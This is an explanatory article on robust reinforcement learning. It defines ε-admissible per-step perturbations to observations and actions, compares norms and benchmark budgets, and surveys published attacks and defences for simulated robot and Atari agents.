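# The ε-admissible perturbation model in robust reinforcement learning: per-step limits on state and action adversaries

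## Reinforcement learning under attack: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect as much numerical reward as possible. Researchers have used it to play Go at a superhuman level, control robots and plan the movements of driverless cars. From 2017 onwards, they also showed that a trained agent can fail badly when someone slightly alters the sensor readings it receives. Altering the commands it sends to its motors can do similar damage. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how severe such failures can become and how to train agents that are less vulnerable to them.

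Any measurement of robustness depends on what the attacker may do. Most work in the field lets the attacker make any change at each time step, as long as its size does not exceed a fixed number, ε. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) formalized this assumption as "ε-admissible adversary perturbations". They also argued that it ignores how real disturbances are related over time, since wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment seldom blows to the northwest at the next.

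### A hopping robot as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as an agent and an environment that interact in discrete steps. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ and the agent selects an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ, a single number, and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ from state s after action a.

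*Hopper*, a simulated test environment in the Gymnasium software library, is a convenient example. The agent controls a two-dimensional, one-legged figure and must make it hop forward. The figure has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. The state consists of the positions and velocities of these body parts. Every 0.008 seconds, the agent chooses an action, which consists of three numbers between −1 and 1 for the torques at the hinges.

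"Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Positions alone are not enough, because a torso 1.3 metres above the ground may be rising or falling, and what happens next depends on which. Once the state also includes velocities, the simulator can compute what happens next without any further history.

At each step the hopper earns

r = 1 + (forward speed in metres per second) − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques).

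The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The last term is a small penalty for effort, which reaches only 0.003 with all three torques at their limits. An episode (one run of the task) ends early if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 metres or leans by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in an episode. A hopper that averages two metres per second earns about 3 per step, and so about 3,000 over a full episode. If it falls after 200 steps at that speed, its return is about 600. Theoretical work often deals with tasks that never end, where a plain sum could grow without limit, and there the return discounts later rewards:

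G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a constant reward of 3 per step, continued indefinitely, has a discounted total of 300.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes a list of numbers and outputs an action or a distribution over actions. Training adjusts the network, and the policy stays fixed afterwards.

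The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Two states with the same immediate reward can have very different values. A hopper in mid-stride and a hopper leaning at 0.19 radians may earn the same reward at this step, but the leaning one is about to fall and will earn almost no reward afterwards. A far-sighted attacker therefore pushes the agent towards states of low value, even when doing so does not reduce the agent's immediate reward.

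### True state and observation

So far the policy has received the state itself, but in practice it receives an observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. The simulated hopper has six positions and six velocities. By default, Gymnasium gives the agent only eleven of these numbers, omitting the distance travelled along the ground, and clips the velocities to between −10 and 10. The simulator still uses the full state to compute the reward and the next step.

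A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models incomplete observations by assigning a fixed probability to each observation in each state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that fixed probabilities cannot express an adversary who deliberately picks the worst observation. They give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, the car may drive into a wall, although the error does not change the wall or the car's real position.

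### Where the attacker enters the loop

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step at the moments when information passes between agent and environment, since an attacker can intercept it then. The ε-admissible model covers two kinds of attacker, and a step with them runs as follows.

1. The environment is in the true state sₜ and sends out an observation of it.
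2. **A state adversary acts here.** It replaces the observation with a false one.
3. The policy chooses an action aₜ on the basis of whatever observation it has received.
4. **An action adversary acts here.** It replaces aₜ with an altered action.
5. The environment computes the reward and the next state from the true state and the action that reached it.

The agent under attack is the victim, and the perturbation, pₜ, is what the attacker adds to the observation or the action at step t. The established name "state adversary" is misleading, because this attacker changes only the observation, not the true state. McMahan and colleagues call a falsified reading an "observation attack" and use "state attack" for a change to the environment itself, such as physically moving the robot. Much of the literature also uses s for both the state and the observation, on the simplifying assumption that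 an unattacked agent observes the full state.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) states that a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision. Suppose the hopper leans at 0.15 radians and a state adversary reports 0.05. The false number does harm only if the policy responds with torques that suit a nearly upright robot. An action adversary can do harm even when the policy reads the lean correctly and chooses the right torques, because it alters the torques before they reach the hinges.

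McMahan and colleagues also analyse attacks on the reward signal. These matter only while an agent is learning, because a fixed policy does not use rewards. The ε-admissible model covers trained agents in use, not tampering with training, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) classes as poisoning.

### What an attack model must specify

A claim that a policy is robust has no definite meaning unless it states what the policy is robust against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a stated threat model, a proposed defence is either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. They ask for the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities to be stated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, adds that attack success rates obtained under different threat models cannot be compared directly.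 For an agent that acts over many steps, a usable attack model must specify four things.

**Goal.** The attacker usually wants to minimize the victim's return. It may instead want to induce a particular behaviour, such as making the victim's actions match a policy of the attacker's choosing as often as possible. Some attackers aim only to push each action as far as possible from the one the policy would otherwise have chosen. This kind of attack is easier to compute, but a large change in action is not necessarily harmful.

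A white-box attacker knows the victim's network in full and can calculate which small change to the input alters the output most. A black-box attacker can only watch the victim or send it queries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

**Timing.** A model of an attack must specify whether the attacker acts during or after training, whether it acts at every step or only at some, and what it has seen before it acts. For instance, an action adversary may know the action that the policy has just chosen.

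The attacker can choose only from a set of permitted perturbations, called the **admissible set**. McMahan and colleagues limit the attacker this way because some manipulations are physically impossible and others would arouse suspicion. In their framework, the permitted perturbations can depend on the current state, observation and action.

Without a limit on the adversary's changes, the problem has no useful solution. An unlimited action adversary chooses all three of the hopper's torques itself, so the victim's policy has no influence on the return and every policy is equally good. An unlimited state adversary can show the policy the same observation at every step. A policy that acts only on its latest observation then behaves exactly like one that ignores its sensors. Its worst-case return can therefore be no better than the ordinary return of that blind policy, which false observations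 cannot harm. This means the best guarantee always belongs to some policy that ignores its observations, and a hopper controlled by such a policy soon falls. Zhang and colleagues restrict their adversary for this reason, among others. Schott and colleagues describe a similar outcome when training against an extremely large set of altered environments, where the policy drifts towards giving every action equal probability in every state.

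### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Limiting the size of a perturbation requires a norm, which turns a list of numbers into one number. If an action adversary adds 0.2 to the hopper's first torque, subtracts 0.1 from the second and adds 0.2 to the third, the perturbation is (0.2, −0.1, 0.2). The three commonly used norms each give it a different size.

| Norm | Rule | Size of (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) | Shape of the norm ball |
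|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | 0.2 | cube |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | √0.09 = 0.3 | sphere with its interior |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute entries | 0.5 | octahedron |

The norm ball of radius ε contains every point within distance ε of a given centre, measured in the chosen norm. With ε = 0.2, the perturbation above lies inside the ℓ∞ ball and outside the other two. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each entry separately, so the attacker may change every torque by up to 0.2 at the same time. Under the ℓ1 limit, the absolute changes must sum to at most 0.2, so an attacker that changes the first torque by 0.2 must leave the others alone. The ℓ2 limit, which uses ordinary straight-line distance, falls between them. In three dimensions the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, of which the ℓ2 ball fills about 52 per cent and the ℓ1 ball, an octahedron, about 17 per cent.

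The gaps between these norms widen as the number of entries grows. The hopper's observation has eleven entries, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of ε but an ℓ2 size of about 3.3ε. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is specified. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack limited in ℓ∞ norm instead may reveal a real weakness, but it does not disprove the claim.

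### Worst-case return

Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π when it faces attacker ν, and N for the set of all attackers whose perturbations stay within the admissible set. The worst-case return of π is the smallest value that any of them can force:

worst-case return of π = minimum of J(π, ν) over all ν in N.

Suppose N contained only three attackers, and the hopper's return was 3,000 against one that does nothing, 2,700 against one that adds random jitter and 600 against one that conceals a forward lean. Its worst-case return would be 600. Adding attackers to N can lower this figure but never raise it, so the result depends on the choice of admissible set as well as the policy. Zhang and colleagues define the value of a fixed policy under attack as this minimum over adversaries. Training a robust policy adds a second optimisation, which is to choose the policy whose worst-case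 return is highest. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as a max–min problem.

Random testing is a poor substitute for finding the minimum. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it at once. The minimum is the result under the most damaging admissible strategy, however hard that strategy is to find, so it also covers attackers with less skill or information.

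McMahan and colleagues show that when the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an MDP of its own, so it can be trained by the same methods as the victim. The perturbations are its actions, and if the aim is only to do damage, its reward is the negative of the victim's. Solving this MDP exactly gives the victim's minimum return. The training methods find the optimal attack in small problems, but against a neural network that controls a robot they usually find only a strong one, and a stronger one may exist. If the best attack so far reduces the hopper's return to 600, its true worst-case return is 600 or less. Such experiments can show that a policy is fragile, but a failed attack does not prove it safe. A proof of safety, called a certificate, has to cover every perturbation in the admissible set.

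## The definition: perturbations no larger than ε at each step

Definition 3.1 of Liang and colleagues fixes the admissible set with a single inequality, written once for observations and once for actions. At step t, a state adversary adds a perturbation pₜ to the true state sₜ, and the victim receives s̃ₜ = sₜ + pₜ. The perturbation is admissible if

‖sₜ − s̃ₜ‖ ≤ ε.

An action adversary adds pₜ to the action aₜ that the policy has chosen. The environment receives ãₜ = aₜ + pₜ, and the condition becomes

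‖aₜ − ãₜ‖ ≤ ε.

The tilde marks the altered version of a quantity, and the double bars stand for a norm. Since the altered version differs from the original by pₜ, both conditions reduce to ‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε. The attacker may pick any point in a norm ball of radius ε around the true observation or the intended action. The per-step budget ε is the same at every step and in every state.

With ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, for example, an attacker may change the torques (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, −0.30, 0.00) but not to (0.65, −0.20, 0.10). The definition uses ε for both state and action attacks, but sensor readings and torques are different quantities, so an experiment that attacks both needs a separate value of ε for each.

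### What the inequality leaves open

The norm bars in Definition 3.1 have no subscript, so the norm is unspecified, although Liang and colleagues refer to ℓp norms in general elsewhere in the paper. The units of ε are also unspecified. The choice of either can change the attacker's strength many times over.

The inequality limits the size of the perturbation but not what the attacker knows when choosing it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave the same budgets to attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first had full access to the victim's network, the second knew the training algorithm but not the random initialization, and the third knew neither. The attackers did less damage the less they knew. In Liang and colleagues' pseudocode for their action adversary, the perturbation depends only on the state, not on the action the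 policy has just chosen.

Earlier perturbations don't limit what is admissible at the current step, though the attacker may remember them and plan around them. An attacker that has just added ε to a reading may subtract ε at the next step, a swing of 2ε, and one that has used the full ε 999 times may use it again. Liang and colleagues wrote their companion definition to address this by limiting how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next.

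### The same ε in three norms

For the hopper's eleven readings, how much an attacker can change at ε = 0.075 depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can shift all eleven readings by 0.075 at once. An attacker that spreads its change evenly can shift each reading by only about 0.023 under the ℓ2 norm and about 0.007 under the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 ball has less than a thousandth of the volume of the ℓ∞ cube, and the ℓ1 ball has about one part in 40 million.

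Huang and colleagues compensated for this by giving the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attackers larger radii. A perturbation that changes each of d inputs by exactly ε has ℓ∞ size ε, ℓ2 size ε√d and ℓ1 size εd, and they used these sizes as the three radii. For the hopper, with d = 11 and ε = 0.075, the radii are 0.075, 0.249 and 0.825.

The choice of norm changes the attacker's best perturbation. Suppose a policy computes one torque as a weighted sum of the eleven readings, with a weight of 1 on the torso's lean and 0.1 on each of the other ten. To move the torque as far as possible, an ℓ∞ attacker shifts every reading by 0.075, which changes the torque by 0.075 × (1 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.15. An ℓ1 attacker uses its whole budget on the lean, and an ℓ2 attacker shifts each reading in proportion to its weight.

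| Norm | Matched radius | Value for the hopper | Torque shift if every radius is 0.075 | Torque shift at the matched radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| ℓ2 | ε√d | 0.249 | 0.079 | 0.261 |
| ℓ1 | εd | 0.825 | 0.075 | 0.825 |

The ℓ∞ attacker is the strongest of the three when the radii are equal, but the weakest when they are matched, because the matched ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ cube and the matched ℓ1 ball contains both. The matched ℓ1 attacker therefore has all the options of the other two and many more, and it can move the torque across two fifths of its range. Huang and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks lowered returns most for a given ε, partly because of how they set the radii.

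The effect is much larger for images. Huang and colleagues attacked policies that play Atari games from the last four screen images. Each image is 84 by 84 pixels, so a policy has 28,224 inputs, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.001, the matched ℓ2 radius is 0.168 and the ℓ1 radius is 28.2. The ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.001, while the ℓ1 attacker can turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack drew a false ball below the real one.

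The norm also affects how an attack program keeps perturbations within the limit ε. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trained attacker that proposes a perturbation of any size, which the program then moves back into the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, the program clips each entry separately, which can change the perturbation's direction. With ε = 0.075, a proposal of (0.20, −0.10, 0.02) becomes (0.075, −0.075, 0.02). For an ℓ2 ball, the program would shrink the whole vector to about (0.067, −0.033, 0.007) and keep its direction.

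### Units and normalisation

The hopper's observation has eleven entries, measured in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, so a single ε makes sense only once they share a common scale. In their 2020 experiments on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues applied the ℓ∞ limit to normalised states. For agents trained with DDPG, one of their algorithms, they specify the scale as each entry's standard deviation, σ, in data from an ordinarily trained agent that was not under attack. σ measures how widely a reading typically varies around its average. After each entry is divided by its σ, a perturbation of ε corresponds to a physical error of ε × σ.

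The standard deviations in the following table are invented for illustration.

| Hopper reading | Standard deviation (invented) | Largest false shift at ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.10 m | 7.5 mm |
| Knee angle | 0.20 rad | 0.015 rad (0.9 degrees) |
| Knee angular velocity | 4.0 rad/s | 0.30 rad/s |

Without normalisation, the same ε would let the attacker misreport the height by 75 millimetres and the knee angle by 4.3 degrees, but the velocity by only 0.075 radians per second, less than 2 per cent of its usual variation. The designers' choice of units in the simulator would alone make the attacker powerful on some readings and almost powerless on others.

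Normalisation removes this accident but makes the attacker's physical strength depend on how the robot moves. If a second hopper has a more vigorous gait, so that its knee velocity has a standard deviation of 6 radians per second, ε = 0.075 permits an error of 0.45 instead of 0.30. Two agents tested at the same ε can therefore face attackers of different physical strength if each is normalised by its own data. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using data from one baseline agent, trained with DDPG, to normalise all of them. Normalisation also permits only a very small error in a reading that hardly varies in normal operation, even if its sensor is poor.

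### Where the customary values come from

Most of the ε values in the next table come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments. The HalfCheetah value and the lower Ant value come from their 2021 paper. All are ℓ∞ radii, and those for the robots apply to normalised readings. The last column gives the ℓ2 size of a perturbation that changes every reading by ε.

| Environment | Task | Readings | ε | ℓ2 size |
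|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one-legged hopping | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Walker2d | two-legged walking in a plane | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged running in a plane | 17 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Ant | four-legged walking | 111 | 0.2, later 0.15 | 2.1, later 1.6 |
| Humanoid | two-legged walking in three dimensions | 376 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| InvertedPendulum | balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
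| Reacher | moving a two-jointed arm to a target | 11 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Atari games | playing from screen images | pixels | 1/255 | depends on image size |

Hopper and Humanoid have the same ε of 0.075, but an attacker on Humanoid can change 376 readings by up to that amount each, so the perturbation can be almost six times as large in the ℓ2 norm as on Hopper.

Zhang and colleagues offer "bounded sensor measurement errors" as an example of what a set of permitted perturbations might represent, but they do not derive any of these values from measured sensor error. The tasks are simulations, so the robots have no physical sensors to measure. The values also vary too widely to interpret easily as sensor accuracy. Relative to normal variation, Reacher's readings would have to be 30 times less accurate than Walker2d's. If Reacher's readings followed a bell curve, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations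 would raise an average reading above 93 per cent of those the agent normally sees. The Atari value of 1/255 has a clear meaning, as the smallest step between two shades in an ordinary digital image, but it comes from the image format rather than a camera's noise.

Later researchers adopted the figures so that their results would be comparable. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues said they set their budgets similarly to those of the year before. Liang and colleagues used the budgets of the methods they were comparing against, and said this kept the comparison fair. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, still used 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, and gave the same reason. Using the same budgets makes sense for a benchmark, because a method tested at a smaller ε would look more robust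 than its rivals even if it weren't. But it provides no evidence that a real attacker or sensor fault would stay within these limits.

Researchers put far more effort into searching the ball than into choosing its size. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against every method in every environment, which used about 33,000 hours of processor time, but they took the radius from earlier work. Papers can also record the radius incorrectly. An appendix table by Zhang and colleagues in 2020 lists a radius of 0.05 for Hopper, but the main results give the same returns under attack for a radius of 0.075.

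Testing at several values of ε makes results more useful to an engineer with a real robot, who can divide a sensor's largest known error by the reading's standard deviation and look up the result on a plot of return against ε. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained with and without their defence this way, and the defended agents kept higher worst returns at every value tried. Liang and colleagues also varied ε, for Hopper and Humanoid.

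But the conversion usually gives different values of ε for different sensors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hopper's knee angle is accurate to 0.002 radians and its knee velocity to 0.4 radians per second. With the standard deviations above, these errors correspond to ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. A single ε must be 0.1 to cover both, which lets an attacker change the angle by ten times its real error. If each reading were divided by its own largest error instead of its standard deviation, ε = 1 would fit every sensor exactly. Zhang and colleagues' general framework allows this because its permitted set can have any shape, but the usual benchmarks do not use it.

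### Impossible states and impossible actions

Definition 3.1 does not require the perturbed point to be a state that could occur. Andam and colleagues add this requirement by limiting their ball to points in the state space that lie within ε of the true state. The requirement excludes nothing if the state space contains every list of eleven numbers, but it excludes a great deal if the state space contains only positions and velocities that the robot can actually have. For example, suppose the hopper is standing with its foot flat on the ground, and the attacker lowers the reported torso height by 7.5 millimetres without changing any of the angles. The reported state then places the foot 7.5 millimetres below the floor.

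There is a good case for letting a state adversary report physically impossible states. A height sensor that reads 7.5 millimetres low produces an impossible combination of height and joint angles, so a rule against impossible states would exclude ordinary sensor errors as well as attacks. The policy network also accepts any eleven numbers, whether or not they are consistent. The drawback is that a victim's worst-case return may come from readings that a simple comparison of height and joint angles would have exposed. The attack algorithms of Zhang and colleagues clip each entry to a permitted range, but this cannot detect an impossible combination of entries.

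The definition also admits actions that the agent's motors cannot carry out. If the policy commands a torque of 0.95 and the attacker adds 0.1, the result is 1.05, although the hopper's torques stop at 1. In the pseudocode of Liang and colleagues, the environment receives the sum of action and perturbation, so the outcome depends on how the simulator handles out-of-range commands. A simulator that clips the command to 1 reduces the effective perturbation to 0.05. If the policy already commands full torque, the attacker can then only reduce it. A simulator that applies the full 1.05 lets the attacker produce more torque than the agent can. Two experiments with the same ε can therefore test different attacks, and readers cannot tell unless both state whether the limit applies before or after clipping.

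Discrete actions cannot be perturbed in this way. An Atari agent, for example, chooses among a few joystick moves, and adding 0.1 to "left" has no meaning. Liang and colleagues consider only continuous observation and action spaces.

### A change that disappears when the image is rounded

Digital images are also discrete. An 8-bit image stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring shades are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of that gap.

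Huang and colleagues report that ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.001 often cut an agent's return by half or more, although the altered images were identical to the originals once converted to 8 bits. For example, a pixel with a stored value of 100 has a scaled brightness of 100/255 = 0.3922. If the attacker raises this by 0.001 to 0.3932, converting back gives 0.3932 × 255 = 100.26, which rounds to 100.

Such an attack works only if the attacker can alter the scaled numbers after the image is converted from 8-bit form but before they reach the network. An attacker who tampers with the scene, the camera or a stored image file cannot do this, because 8-bit storage erases the perturbation. Definition 3.1 does not distinguish between these attackers because it depends only on the size of a perturbation, not where it enters the system.

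If the victim rounds its input back to 8 bits, an attack with ε = 0.001 has no effect, because the ball of that radius around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. At ε = 1/255, rounding no longer guarantees any protection, because each pixel can keep its shade or move one shade up or down. For a single image of 84 by 84 pixels, that leaves up to 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images.

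## State adversaries: false observations within the ball

Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in 2020, and it became the standard model of a state adversary. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) for every state s, which contains the observations that an adversary may show the victim when the true state is s. If B(s) is a norm ball of radius ε around s, the permitted perturbations are those of Definition 3.1.

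The adversary is a function ν that maps each true state s to a false observation ν(s) in B(s). The victim draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the reward and the next state still depend on s. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change over time. If an attacker reports a lean of 0.05 radians for a particular state of the hopper, it must therefore report the same lean whenever that state recurs.

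A real attacker could vary its false observations or base them on earlier ones, but neither would help against a fixed victim without memory. The attacker then faces an MDP, which has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Assuming such a policy does restrict the attacker when the victim remembers past observations, because the best false observation for the same true state may then change over time.

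### Computing the worst case for a fixed policy

Write Ṽ(s) for the value of state s when the victim follows a fixed policy π and faces the strongest adversary. It satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

For each permitted false observation ŝ, the sum combines the actions the victim would take after seeing ŝ, the reward for those actions and the value of the next state. The adversary picks the ŝ with the lowest total. It can minimise each state separately because its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, a property called rectangularity.

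To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for the values, applies the right-hand side to every state and repeats. This works because the operation is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, and γ = 0.99. For a given false observation, both calculations use the same rewards and probabilities, so their results differ by at most γ times an average of the original differences, which is at most 9.9. Taking the minimum over false observations does not widen the gap, because if every number in a list changes by at most 9.9, the smallest number also changes by at most 9.9.

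Each sweep thus shrinks the largest difference by at least 1 per cent. Guesses that start 100 apart are less than 1 apart after 459 sweeps. A sweep leaves the true worst-case values unchanged, so every starting guess converges to them.

The procedure needs a manageable list of states and permitted observations. The hopper has infinitely many of both, so researchers have to estimate the worst case for agents like it by other means.

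### Three states in which the best policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues use a tiny example to show how much an adversary changes the problem. Three states form a ring, and the victim can either stay where it is or move on to the next state. In state 1, moving on earns 1 and staying earns nothing. In states 2 and 3, staying earns 1 and moving on earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any of the three states, whatever the truth. (The transitions printed in the paper contradict its own results; these are the ones that reproduce them.)

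Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from state 1 and then stays in state 2. It earns 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Under attack, the same policy earns nothing. When the victim is in state 1, the adversary reports state 2, so the victim stays. When it is in state 2 or 3, the adversary reports state 1, so the victim moves on.

A victim that chooses its action by coin toss at every step does better. In each state exactly one of the two actions gives a reward, so its reward averages 0.5 per step, and no false observation can change that. The table shows the values of several policies under attack. Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last follows from the same equations.

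| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. Here, six of the eight deterministic policies stay after some reports and move on after others, so the adversary can trigger whichever action earns nothing. The other two, "always move on" and "always stay", each do worse than the coin from at least one starting state.

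The example also has no optimal memoryless policy, meaning one that is best from all three states. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the victim must stay whatever it observes, including when the report is "state 1". It then earns nothing if it starts in state 1, where flipping the coin earns 50. With finitely many states, a best memoryless policy exists for any single starting state, but the theorem rules out a single policy that is best from all of them, so a designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

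Policies that ignore their observations do best here because the adversary may report any state. In a milder example from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid towards a target while avoiding traps, and the adversary may report only a cell next to the true one. The agent uses an exact table of values rather than a neural network. It reaches the target easily when there is no attack, but repeatedly runs into a trap when there is one. The weakness therefore lies in the policy itself, not in the oversensitivity for which neural networks are known.

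Memory helped here. When the adversary's strategy is fixed, the victim faces a POMDP, in which past observations and actions carry information about the true position. Zhang and colleagues computed a controller with eight memory states for the same adversary, and it earned close to the maximum return. But a new adversary trained to exploit that controller might do more damage.

### A limit on the loss

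Zhang and colleagues also prove that a victim loses little if false observations barely change its actions. Their Theorem 5 states that, in every state,

loss of value ≤ α × (largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ)),

where the maximum covers all states s and all permitted observations ŝ. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the victim chooses left and right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a false observation makes them 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.1. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions with no action in common have distance 1.

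The proof treats the attacked victim as an unattacked agent with a slightly different policy, and applies an earlier bound on how far the values of two policies can differ. Changed actions cost reward immediately and also lead to different states, where further losses accumulate. This makes the constant α very large. Andam and colleagues found that the original proof had dropped a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and they corrected the constant to

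α = 2 × (largest absolute reward) / (1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 the correction adds only 1 per cent. If no reward exceeds 3 in size, α is 60,000, whereas the value of a state cannot exceed 300. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 30 only if the adversary cannot shift the action probabilities by more than 0.0005 in any state. If the adversary can shift them by more than 0.01, the bound allows a loss of more than 600, which is more than any possible loss. The theorem is therefore of little use for certifying a policy on a long task. It has mainly influenced training, because it gives a reason to keep the policy nearly constant across the ball.

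### Searching the ball for the worst observation

Gradient search is the way to estimate the worst case that takes the least computation. A program calculates how a small change to each reading would affect some measure of harm, moves the observation in the most harmful direction, returns it to the ball if it has left, and repeats. The strength of the attack depends on the measure. In the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, the measure is how much the false observation changes the victim's action distribution.

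Robust Sarsa (RS), another attack from the 2020 paper, first learns an action-value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return if the victim takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The attack then searches for the false observation that triggers the action with the lowest Q in the true state. Some earlier attacks searched for an observation that itself had a low value, such as one that shows an upright hopper falling. Such an observation does harm only if the hopper's response is bad when it is upright.

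*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks of this kind myopic because they choose each false observation separately. Even a perfect Q is calculated as if the attack ended after the current step, so an attacker that minimises it does not plan a sequence of false observations. In the paper's illustration, a myopic attacker only keeps the victim from its best action at each step, while the strongest attacker steers the victim towards a trap.

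In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network to solve the attacker's MDP, which produces an adversary that can plan. The method only has to run the victim and record the results, so it needs no access to the victim's network. RS reduced the return of an ordinary HalfCheetah agent from 7,117 to 489, while the learned adversary reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

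Large observations make this kind of learning hard because the adversary has to choose a value for every pixel. When Sun and colleagues tried it on the Atari game Pong, the victim still scored 20 out of a possible 21. Their own method, PA-AD, relies on the fact that a false observation affects the environment only through the victim's action. A network called the director learns which way to push the action at each step. A search program called the actor then looks in the ball for the observation that pushes it furthest in that direction. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting every pixel.

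Sun and colleagues prove that this division produces the strongest attack in the ball if both parts solve their problems exactly. The actor needs full access to the victim's network. In Pong, PA-AD reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible, with ε = 0.0002, a perturbation so small that rounding the input to 8 bits would erase it.

### Using the ball in training

Defenders use the same ball to train their agents. **SA regularisation**, which Zhang and colleagues derived from Theorem 5, adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective. At each sampled state, a program searches the ball for the observation that most changes the policy's output, and the penalty grows with that change.

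SA-PPO applies this to PPO, a common training algorithm. The policies here output an average action plus random noise. For a single torque with noise of standard deviation σ, the penalty is the squared change in the average torque divided by 2σ². If a false observation moves the average from 0.50 to 0.70 and σ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. A weight sets how much the penalty counts against the return, and too high a weight makes the agent sluggish. At the highest weight Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021, Hopper's return without an attack was only 1,436.

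SA-DQN is the version for DQN agents, which estimate a value for each action and choose the one with the highest. It applies a penalty when a false observation could bring another action's estimated value close to or above the best action's.

The program can look for the worst observation by gradient search with added noise or by convex relaxation. The search needs noise because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the true observation, so an ordinary gradient search starting there would not move. Convex relaxation replaces parts of the network with simpler functions that bound its output over the whole ball. These bounds may overstate how much the action can change, but they cover every harmful observation in the ball.

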